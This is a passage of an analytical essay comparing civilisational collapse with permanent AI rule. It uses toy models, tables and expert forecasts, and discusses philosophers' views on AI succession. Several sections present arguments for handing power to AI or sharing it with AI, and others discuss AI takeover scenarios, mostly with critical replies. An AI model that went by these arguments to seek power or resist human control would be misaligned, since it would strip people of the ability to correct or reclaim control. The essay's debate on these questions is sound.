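He illustrates the consequence by assuming exactly an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible value. Removing every risk of catastrophe would make that future 20 percentage points more likely, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future the best feasible one would add 90 percentage points of value with a probability of 80%, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. Even raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk of catastrophe.

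If *s* is the chance of survival and *f* is the value of the future given survival, the ratio between the two gains is

*s*(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *s*)*f*).

At 95% and 5% the ratio is 361, and at 99% and 1% it is 9,801. MacAskill doesn't conclude that improving the future should always come first, because it may be much harder to do. He calls this the strongest argument against his position.

MacAskill defends a figure of only 10% for a world without war or poverty by arguing that such a "common-sense utopia" keeps the outline of our own society and removes its obvious faults, so it might fall far short of what is possible. But the figure depends heavily on one's moral views. It would be much higher for someone who thinks that ten billion people living well on Earth would be about as good as any larger civilisation.

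If MacAskill is roughly right, the loss from AI rule is smaller than talk of humanity's potential suggests. Suppose people would have achieved 10% of the best feasible value. If an AI took over and created nothing worthwhile, only that 10% would be lost, because people would never have achieved the other 90%. An AI-run future that achieved 5% of the best feasible value would be half as good as the human one, and at 50% it would be five times as good.

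MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment among the catastrophes that leave a future worth about nothing. But he accepts that a society run by AI systems could come close to the best future if those systems found the right moral view and acted on it. He gives self-government no value of its own in his figures, because he sets aside whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process.

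The low figure is also partly a reason to protect human agency. MacAskill's immediate aim is "viatopia", a state from which society can steer towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future looks like. Such a society would face very little existential risk, let many moral views flourish and make its major decisions thoughtfully. People on course for 10% could try to build viatopia, but they could not do so under an AI with fixed goals.

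### Whether AI could be a worthy successor

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether an AI that did not share human goals might still be morally valuable. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* tries to analyse his argument. Christiano distinguishes between an AI that wants good things and an AI that is a moral patient, meaning a being whose own welfare matters. An AI that wants only paperclips might still be able to suffer. It would then be wrong to torture it, but its ability to suffer would not be a reason to give it control of the galaxy.

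Conversely, Greaves observes that an AI with no experiences might fill the universe with other beings that lived very well. She argues that, from an impartial point of view, its takeover need not be an existential catastrophe, even if humans died out. She says the same of a takeover by sentient AI. On her account, humans matter so much among the Earth's species because of their intelligence and capacity for welfare, and another kind of being could have both.

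Christiano gives a deliberately implausible example of how AI could be built. Researchers simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. Nobody would have aligned these beings with human wishes, but they might love their children and make music. Unaligned AI is therefore not necessarily worthless. The example is less informative about AI that companies train to be useful to customers, because that training need not produce friendship or joy.

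Some thinkers welcome succession by AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children". The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should prepare for succession and not resist it. Hanson compares AI to our distant descendants, whose values would differ from ours even if they were human.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett argues on moral grounds for sharing power with AI systems. He expects them to think like people in many respects, and would give even unaligned ones legal rights and some control over the future, as he would human children. He strongly disagrees with many people's values but still respects their autonomy, so he finds it arbitrary to favour human values over AI values just because they are human. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggests that pessimists often picture the paperclip-maximiser, which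 he regards as a stereotype.

Doubts about AI consciousness are not enough to answer him. If AI systems had a 70% chance of being conscious and were otherwise just like people, their welfare would still have 70% of the expected value of ours. It matters more whether they would be like people in other ways, and above all whether they would want to create anything valuable.

But the comparison with children supports sharing power with AI, not permanent AI rule. Parents who give their grown children a vote keep their own, and Barnett asks only for AI to have some control. Anyone unsure whether AI would make a good successor also has reason to wait, because people could still hand over power a century from now if they became convinced, but they could not take it back from a permanent ruler.

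### Handing over power on purpose

The blog post *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the fullest recent case against waiting too long. It argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think hard about morality and change their values in response to good arguments. Such systems could be cleverer and more virtuous than people, and could decide quickly enough to keep up with very fast-changing technology.

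The blogger Bentham's Bulldog compares three possible worlds. In the best, someone uses the universe's resources according to the correct moral values. In the second, reasonable moral theories reach a compromise, perhaps with each theory getting votes in proportion to how many people would hold it after careful thought. In the third, much as now, no particular moral view guides how resources are used. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that each world has less than a tenth of the value of the one before, so the third is worth less than 1% of the first. A successful handover to AI would probably lead to the first world if there are objective moral truths and to the second if there are not. Human control would probably lead to the third.

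A disagreement about population shows how choosing the wrong moral theory could waste so much. Suppose the same resources could support either 100 people with a welfare of 10 each or 10,000 people with a welfare of 1 each. Under totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, the small population scores 1,000 and the large one 10,000. Under a critical-level theory, a new life is good only if its welfare is above some threshold, which is subtracted from each person's welfare before adding. With a threshold of 5, the small population scores 500 and the large one −40,000, far worse than an empty world. Philosophers have not settled which theory is right, but a civilisation that spread across the galaxy would be acting on one answer or another.

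Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping people in charge with AI as their adviser, because people would ignore the most important advice. For example, wild animals vastly outnumber humans and may suffer terribly, but most people have never thought about whether this matters, and an AI that told them it did might persuade very few. Bentham's Bulldog compares giving humans a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

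The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone can see who wins at chess, but no similar test would show that an AI had become better than people at ethics. The blogger suggests designing benchmarks and asking professional philosophers to judge the AI, but it could pass by persuading the philosophers with arguments that were wrong. The estimates of value are also guesses.

Bentham's Bulldog also addresses the loss of self-government, noting that citizens already hand power to elected representatives and that few people object to children being unable to vote. Humans could also strike a bargain to keep the solar system while AI used the rest of the universe for its moral projects. Few people have plans for distant galaxies, so this would give most people what they want.

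Citizens, however, can vote their representatives out, and most children get the vote when they grow up. The bargain is more attractive because people would still decide together how to live on their own planets. But they could not enforce the bargain if the AI were much stronger.

The blogger also argues that far-future values will seem alien to us whoever is in charge, because values will change a great deal by then unless somebody locks them in. This is a fair reply to people who object only that an AI's values might look strange, but a weaker one to people who want each generation to take part in the change.

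Bentham's Bulldog would accept permanent AI rule only with strong evidence beforehand that the systems are aligned, good at philosophy, stable in their preferences and reliable in smaller jobs, such as running a company. The systems should also be unwilling to lock in their own values, and people should have a legal way to take power back if the handover comes too early. The blogger points out that human rule is also risky, since people have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. An AI that took power by force, or gained it because companies were competing to cut costs, might meet none of the blogger's conditions.

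### Futures worse than extinction

An AI that was indifferent to suffering might cause an enormous amount of it. Pain presumably evolved because it guides animals' behaviour, and an AI might build worker programs that felt pain if that were an efficient way to control them. If an AI civilisation like this spread across the galaxy and its suffering outweighed the good in it, human extinction would have been better.

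MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. A future would then be worse than nothing if it contained more than a quarter as much suffering as happiness at a weight of 4, or more than a tenth at a weight of 10. He still thinks improving good futures is probably more important, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of bad things, but he is far from certain.

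People could also create a future of mass suffering. Bentham's Bulldog fears that they might spread factory farming through space or refuse to take the interests of digital minds seriously. So this danger counts against AI rule only if AI would be more likely than people to cause such suffering, or less likely to stop it.

Protecting human agency might even require some of the mistreatment. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if developers create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to treat those systems ethically while also keeping them from threatening humanity. Developers might need to monitor such a system constantly, shape its desires to suit its owners and switch it off when it disobeyed, all of which would be appalling if done to a person.

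If self-government is valuable in itself, AI systems of this kind would have a claim to it too. Bentham's Bulldog cites a rough estimate from Bostrom that digital minds could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one. At that ratio, equal political rights would give them nearly all the power. So valuing self-government does not by itself justify permanent rule by humans alone.

### When AI rule would be an existential catastrophe

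Greaves uses extinction as the benchmark. On her approach, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

expected value before − expected value given *C* > *α* × (expected value before − expected value given immediate extinction),

where *α* is a large fraction, such as 50% or 90%. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 and immediate, painless extinction would reduce that to 0.

| Value of the future under AI | Loss compared with extinction | Is it an existential catastrophe? |
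|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30% | No |
| 20 | 80% | Yes if *α* is 50%, no if it is 90% |
| 0 | 100% | Yes |
| −50 | 150% | Yes, and worse than extinction |

A kind AI might belong in the first row, unless losing self-government were bad enough to move the world into the second. The definition allows for that, because Greaves counts a large enough loss of something other than welfare. She also discusses the term "existential eucatastrophe", which Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested for an event that greatly increases the future's expected value. If people were heading for a future worth 10 and AI would bring about one worth 50, its rise to power would be a eucatastrophe by this measure.

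The loss can also be complete before anyone knows about it. In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement hopes to defeat it, unaware that AI has already made the regime permanent. When people find out, their estimate of the future's value collapses. Greaves would prefer to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that the discovery was only evidence of it. She therefore favours calculating expected value from what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. With gradual disempowerment, too, people could learn decades afterwards that their loss of control had become irreversible.

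She also doesn't require the loss to be certain. If people had a 1% chance of overthrowing a dictatorship that would otherwise last until extinction, the best future would still be possible. She would nevertheless call the takeover an existential catastrophe, because it would have removed nearly all the expected value. If people then did overthrow the dictatorship, that would be a eucatastrophe.

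This approach assumes that early extinction would be extremely bad. Greaves acknowledges that some moral theories imply otherwise, and anyone who holds one of them would need a different benchmark.

### Present people and future people

Moral theories differ on which of the two disasters is worse. The table compares a collapse that kills billions before civilisation recovers with permanent rule by the kind AI.

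| What matters most | Collapse followed by recovery | Permanent rule by a kind AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare of everyone who ever lives | Terrible, but small beside the future that follows recovery | Could be far worse or far better, depending on what people would have achieved |
| People alive now | One of the worst things that could happen | Little harm, and perhaps a large benefit |
| Self-government for its own sake | Survivors can govern themselves again | A total and permanent loss |
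| Reducing suffering | Terrible at the time, with unclear effects later | Good if the AI prevents suffering better than people would |

Under totalism, the permanence of a loss outweighs other considerations because even a slight difference in quality adds up over such a long time. On Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, a future that was permanently 1% worse would lose the value of 10<sup>14</sup> lives, which is more than ten thousand times the world's present population.

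According to some "person-affecting" theories, the far future matters much less, because an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody. Either disaster would change who met whom and which children were born, so within a few generations the world would contain completely different people than it would have otherwise. A different history could not have been better for the people alive in the year 3000, since they would not have existed in it. On this view the collapse is clearly worse, because it would kill billions of people. A kind AI that cured most diseases might even be good for people alive today, unless they cared a great deal about having a say.

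Many people who hold such views still think it is bad to create someone who will suffer terribly, though they see no duty to create someone who will be happy. On that view, a cruel AI-run future could be worse than the collapse after all.

People can care about the far future and still feel special obligations to those already living. MacAskill accepts that such obligations generally favour preventing near-term catastrophes. They are a reason to prevent a war, a plague or a violent AI takeover, but a weaker reason to prevent a peaceful handover of control to AI.

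The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the very large estimates themselves. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that a civilisation in great danger every century is unlikely to have a long future. Suppose each century that people survive is worth *v*, and that each century brings a chance *r* of existential catastrophe. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

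With *r* at one in six, Ord's estimate for this century, the future is worth only 5*v*. If a billion people are alive at a time and each lives for a century, that is about 5 billion lives, compared with Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup>. A collapse that killed 7 billion people today would then end more lives than the expected future contains. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the value of the future from 5*v* to 6*v*, a gain of one century's value.

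The risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million a century, and stay there, to restore the larger figure. People who believe we are living through a brief "time of perils" expect roughly such a fall, but Thorstad thinks their arguments for it are weak. Anyone who cites high danger as a reason to care about the far future has to explain why that danger will nearly vanish.

His challenge reduces the value of what people would have achieved by themselves, because their civilisation would probably have been short-lived, but it does not weaken every worry about AI rule. An AI able to hold power for a million years must have almost eliminated the risks to its rule, so the world it governed could last far longer than ours. If people and other minds lived well in that world, a totalist might prefer it to a human civilisation that lasted another 500 years. If they lived in misery, its length would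 make it far worse than either a collapse or extinction.

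## How the two losses compare

One way to compare the two disasters is to ask what share of the future's long-run value each would destroy. Suppose that people get safely through the AI transition and civilisation then collapses. Let *u* be the chance that the survivors never recover, and *r* the chance that a recovered civilisation suffers an existential catastrophe in the rerun. The share of value lost is

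*u* + (1 − *u*) × *r*.

If people instead lose their agency to AI, let *f* be the chance that the loss is permanent and *s* the share of value that a permanent loss would destroy. The share lost is then

*f* × *s*.

The table works through two versions of each disaster. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

| Disaster | Inputs | Share of long-run value lost |
|---|---|---|
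| Collapse, recovery likely | *u* = 3%, *r* = 10% | 12.7% |
| Collapse, recovery doubtful | *u* = 30%, *r* = 20% | 44% |
| Loss of agency, wasteful AI | *f* = 80%, *s* = 90% | 72% |
| Loss of agency, fairly good AI | *f* = 50%, *s* = 20% | 10% |

When recovery is likely, the survivors fail to rebuild in 3% of cases. In a tenth of the remaining 97%, they rebuild but civilisation goes wrong the second time, so the total failure rate is 12.7%.

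With these inputs, losing control to AI is worse than a collapse whenever the AI is wasteful, which agrees with how writers on existential risk usually rank the two. If the AI rules fairly well, the collapse is worse. Its loss is slightly larger when recovery is likely and more than four times as large when recovery is doubtful.

### What reverses the ranking

For any value of *f*, we can work out how bad permanent AI rule must be before it costs more than a collapse.

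| Chance that the loss of agency is permanent (*f*) | *s* needed if recovery from collapse is likely | *s* needed if recovery is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 13% | above 44% |
| 80% | above 16% | above 55% |
| 50% | above 25% | above 88% |
| 25% | above 51% | impossible |
| 10% | impossible | impossible |

If every combination of *f* and *s* were equally likely, there would be about a 61% chance that losing agency is worse than a collapse from which recovery is likely, but only a 20% chance that it is worse than a collapse from which recovery is doubtful. There is no reason to think the combinations are equally likely, but the gap shows how much the usual ranking depends on confidence that survivors would rebuild.

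On the collapse side, *u* matters most. Raising *u* from 3% to 30% while *r* stays at 10% increases the loss from 12.7% to 37%. Doubling *r* to 20% while *u* stays at 3% increases it only to about 22%.

When recovery is likely, no single change in the table's AI inputs reverses the ranking. If only *s* falls, from 90% to 20%, the loss is still 16%, and if only *f* falls, from 80% to 50%, the loss is 45%. But *s* has by far the widest range of defensible values, because it depends on what people would have made of the future and on which moral theory is right. If AI would use the future better than people would, *s* would be negative and permanence would be an advantage.

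Estimating *f* and *s* separately can also understate the expected loss. Suppose that half of the AI systems that might gain control are kind, with a 40% chance of ruling for ever, and would waste 10% of the future's value if they did. The other half are indifferent, with a 90% chance of ruling for ever, and would waste all of it. The expected loss is 47%. Multiplying the average *f* of 65% by the average *s* of 55% gives only 36%, because it ignores the likelihood that the worst rulers would be the least willing to hand power back.

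In the model, losing agency does no harm if people eventually regain it, even after 10,000 years. The model also leaves out the billions of deaths in a collapse, which are a tiny share of all possible future lives but decisive on some other moral views. Finally, it assumes that a civilisation that gets through the rerun does as well as ours would have, though MacAskill suspects its values would be worse. If that made its future 10% less valuable, the loss from a collapse with likely recovery would rise from 12.7% to about 21%, twice the loss under the fairly good AI.

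### If the collapse comes before the AI transition

A collapse before the transition costs less on this measure, because people have not yet got through the danger that they would have to face again. Let *p* be the chance that our own transition would have ended in existential catastrophe. The share of expected value lost is then

1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*) / (1 − *p*).

| Risk in our own transition (*p*) | *u* = 3%, *r* = 10% | *u* = 30%, *r* = 20% |
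|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% lost | 38% lost |
| 20% | 9% gained | 30% lost |
| 50% | 75% gained | 12% gained |

The gains appear only because the table holds the rerun's risk at 10% or 20% while ours rises to 50%. Anyone who gives our transition a 50% chance of failing needs a reason to think the next civilisation would do so much better. If the rerun is as dangerous as our attempt, *r* and *p* cancel out and the loss is *u*.

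*u* and *r* could also depend on how long recovery takes. According to *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a society that rebuilt after 10,000 years might be better placed than one that rebuilt after 500, because forests would have regrown and the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air. But MacAskill estimates that most of the warming would last longer than 10,000 years, which counts against the point about carbon dioxide, and regrown forests would not make AI easier to control.

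### How likely each disaster is

The smaller loss could still be the greater danger if it were much more likely. If recovery is likely and the AI is wasteful, a collapse would have to be nearly six times as likely as a loss of agency for the expected losses to be equal.

Ord's 2020 estimates are the usual starting point, though they are dated because he made them before the chatbots of the 2020s existed. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These figures cover only disasters that humanity never recovers from, so multiplying them by *f* or *u* again would be a mistake. If there were a 5% chance of a nuclear war that brought down civilisation, his 1 in 1,000 would imply that at most one such collapse in 50 was final. That fraction is close to the lower value of *u* in the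 model and seems to leave out the danger of a rerun.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (described by the Institute and by Hadshar). Its 169 forecasters were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", who had excellent records at predicting world events. They went through four stages of discussion, designed partly to reward accuracy. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century as near 3%. That was the median among AI experts; the superforecasters' median was about 0.4%. Excluding the few answers of zero, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, a threshold several times higher than Rodriguez's minimum viable population.

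AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, asks about a broader outcome. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

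The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest forecasts, from a survey in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a disaster that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow until 2030, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert estimate is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the estimates are 5% and 10%. Under rapid progress, the median expert estimate for a disaster of that size from any cause is 15% by 2100.

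The 10% in this survey and the 10% in the AI Impacts survey measure very different things.

| Forecast | Does peaceful, permanent AI rule count? | Does a deadly collapse followed by recovery count? |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Yes, if it is bad enough | No |
| Tournament question on extinction, 2022 | No | No |
| AI Impacts, 2023 and 2024 | Yes, if it is severe enough | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | No | Yes |

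The threshold for a "catastrophe" varies just as much. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. A million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, whereas a threshold of one tenth of the world's population would mean about 800 million deaths.

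People also disagree about what disempowerment means. Before a February 2026 conference on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. One excluded futures in which people deliberately gave power to a successor that shared many of their values. Another included disempowerment but doubted it would make the future worthless. In the model's terms, each gave a single probability, but they had different values of *s* in mind.

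The estimates also depend on who answers. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio.hu notes that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the same question, but these people had chosen to attend. In one experiment, the general public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers changed the format and the examples. Researchers are less likely to be misled by the format, but they have no record of past extinctions to check their answers against.

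Warnings from well-known people don't fill the gap either. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano is well informed, but "meaningful" could mean anything from 1% to 50%.

The forecasts suggest rough upper limits on the probability of each disaster. A worldwide failure of food, water and power would almost certainly kill a tenth of humanity within five years, so experts who give 15% for any disaster of that size should give less than 15% for a collapse. The AI Impacts answers cover extinction as well as disempowerment, so the median researcher should give less than 10% for disempowerment that people survive. These limits come from different groups and different assumptions, and they are too close to show which disaster is more likely.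 None of the surveys covered how often a collapse would be permanent or how often people would regain lost control, so they provide no estimate of *u* or *f*.

### How each disaster could change the other

People who rely on AI may lose the skills they would need after a collapse. By Rodriguez's figures, if a plague today left 8 million survivors, one to two million of them could farm without machines. If AI-run farms had replaced nine in ten subsistence farmers before the plague, only 100,000 to 200,000 could. Humanity would probably still survive, but far fewer people could teach the others to farm, so *u* would be higher.

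*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports that 62% of Americans see a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The poll is not evidence that anyone has lost a skill. AI could also teach people skills, such as how to repair a pump or deliver a baby.

Dependence would make it harder both to dismiss an AI and to recover from a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki analyse disaster prevention separately from recovery, but they acknowledge that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. A town whose engineers can run its waterworks by hand can switch off a misbehaving AI, and it will still have water if the data centres fail. If those engineers retire without successors, both *f* and *u* rise. A world that had slowly lost its agency would therefore also be less able to survive the failure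 of the systems it depended on.

A collapse could also end AI rule. As long as AI needs people to mine copper and repair power stations, a disaster that scattered those people would stop the machines too. The survivors would be in desperate trouble, but they would be free of AI control. On the model's figures for likely recovery, their long-run prospects would be worth about 87% of a safe civilisation's, compared with 10% under permanent AI rule that wasted nine tenths of the future's value.

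But if robots could already do the mining and repairs, the same disaster might make AI rule more secure. A plague would kill people and leave the machines running. The deaths would remove any bargaining power that human workers still had, and the survivors might have to ask the AI for food. A war that destroyed power stations and chip factories would hurt both people and the AI, and the outcome would depend on whether the AI could rebuild those facilities before people rebuilt their states.

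The damage might also be uneven. One country might keep its data centres, laboratories and automated factories while the rest of the world goes back to farming by hand. It could send medicine and seed to everyone else and shorten their recovery by centuries, but it could also set terms that nobody could refuse. If AI already ran that country, the country's help could extend AI rule to the whole world.

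An AI takeover attempt can cause both disasters at once. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a successful takeover would kill about half the people alive and lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. So we can't add the probability of collapse to the probability of AI control, because some events would count towards both.

### Whether to risk a collapse to prevent AI control

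If losing control to AI would be the worse disaster, accepting some risk of collapse to prevent it might be justified. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued along these lines in a 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under conditions like those at the time, everyone on Earth would die. He called for governments to ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and to enforce the ban even against countries outside the agreement. They should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", he wrote, and accept some risk of nuclear war if the ban required it. He was not calling for a nuclear war, but he thought preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing one.

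An older argument treats the breakdown of industrial society as the goal. Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people, wanted the whole industrial system to break down and argued that the breakdown would be more terrible the longer it was delayed. He predicted that people would drift into depending on machines until switching them off would amount to suicide. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted this prediction in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Joy condemned the murders but thought the prediction deserved an answer, and he proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research by agreement.

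Yudkowsky and Kaczynski weighed collapse against different things. Yudkowsky feared extinction, whereas Kaczynski objected mainly to the loss of freedom, which need not kill anyone.

Suppose that enforcing a ban brings a 20% chance of a war that destroys civilisation and kills 5 billion people. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion, and that a rebuilt civilisation would face the same AI risk we would face without the ban. The table compares someone who puts that risk at 10% and thinks the ban would cut it to 8% with someone who puts it at 95% and thinks the ban would cut it to 50%.

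| | AI risk of 10%, cut to 8% | AI risk of 95%, cut to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without the ban | 0.8 billion | 7.6 billion |
| Expected deaths with the ban | 1.5 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Chance of avoiding existential catastrophe without the ban | 90% | 5% |
| The same chance with the ban | 91% if *u* is 3%, 86% if *u* is 30% | about 41% |

For someone as worried as Yudkowsky, the risk of war is worth taking even if only people alive today matter. For someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%, the ban nearly doubles the expected deaths, and it improves the long-run future only if recovery is very likely. These two people could share the same ethics and still reach opposite conclusions about the ban. The argument therefore depends on the probability of AI catastrophe, which the surveys leave uncertain, and on a guess about how well the ban would work.

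If the feared outcome is peaceful AI rule, it causes no deaths, while the same war still kills a billion people in expectation. To justify the war, someone would have to be confident both that AI rule would be permanent and that it would waste most of the future, and be willing to impose the war on people who had not agreed to it.

The uncertainty about recovery is a further reason for caution about risking war to stop AI. The case for taking that risk depends on survivors rebuilding, but the evidence that they would comes from past disasters in which neighbours could help and from rough calculations about groups of survivors. The war could also fail to stop AI. Governments might drop their safety rules and build military AI faster, or one side might keep its computers while the other lost everything.

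Even a collapse that stopped AI development would only postpone the problem. If survivors recover, they will probably develop AI again, perhaps after learning from old textbooks that neural networks work. A collapse prevents AI permanently only if people never recover, and that would itself be an existential catastrophe. Kaczynski considered in his manifesto whether industry might return, and answered that the people of that time must deal with it because nobody can control events 500 or 1,000 years ahead. That is a poor answer from someone who wants billions of people to suffer a collapse now. The objection is weaker against Yudkowsky's argument, since he wanted a working civilisation to use the delay, but it still applies wherever enforcement leads to the war.

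### Slower development and temporary powers

Slowing AI down by agreement would avoid much of this choice. A delay leaves more time for an ordinary collapse to happen first, but the expected loss from that is small. If the yearly chance of collapse is 0.1%, a 20-year delay adds about a 2% chance of one. With *p* at 10%, the loss from each collapse is 3% or 38% in the table of early collapses. Even when recovery is doubtful, cutting AI risk by less than one percentage point would be enough to make up for the delay's long-run loss. People alive today might lose more, since a delay would also postpone any cures that AI could discover.

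It is much less clear that countries would agree. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. AI researchers are divided too. When AI Impacts asked them in 2024 which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

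Forethought explains the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by racing while the other holds back, although both would prefer a slower race. It is hopeful because the dilemma repeats. If one country sped up, its rival's spies would probably notice, and it would lose the benefits of cooperation. Few leaders would want an economy that doubled every six months, because such rapid growth could remove them from power. Power stations and chip factories are also hard to hide, so governments could limit how many they built each year. Software improvements are much harder to detect, and countries would be most tempted to cheat on those.

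The same analysis recommends making new laws and institutions explicitly temporary. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which helped to persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. Negotiations on permanent terms started five years later and took another four. An AI's authority over a power grid could also begin under an interim agreement.

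Putting an expiry date on an AI's powers lowers *f* in the model. If it halved the chance of permanence from 80% to 40%, the expected loss under a wasteful AI would fall from 72% to 36%. It would also lower *u* if operators had to stay in practice so that they could take the grid back. But an expiry date works only while people can make the AI or its owners obey it, so temporary powers protect people much better from a bad decision than from a rebellion.

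Neither policy would settle what to do about a country that refused to take part. Its rivals could cut off its supply of advanced chips, because the factories and machines that make them are concentrated in a few places, among them Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. That would be slower and less certain to work than an airstrike, but far less likely to start a nuclear war. If the country then made its own chips, its rivals would again have to decide how much risk of war to accept, though they would have had some extra years to find out how dangerous the AI was.
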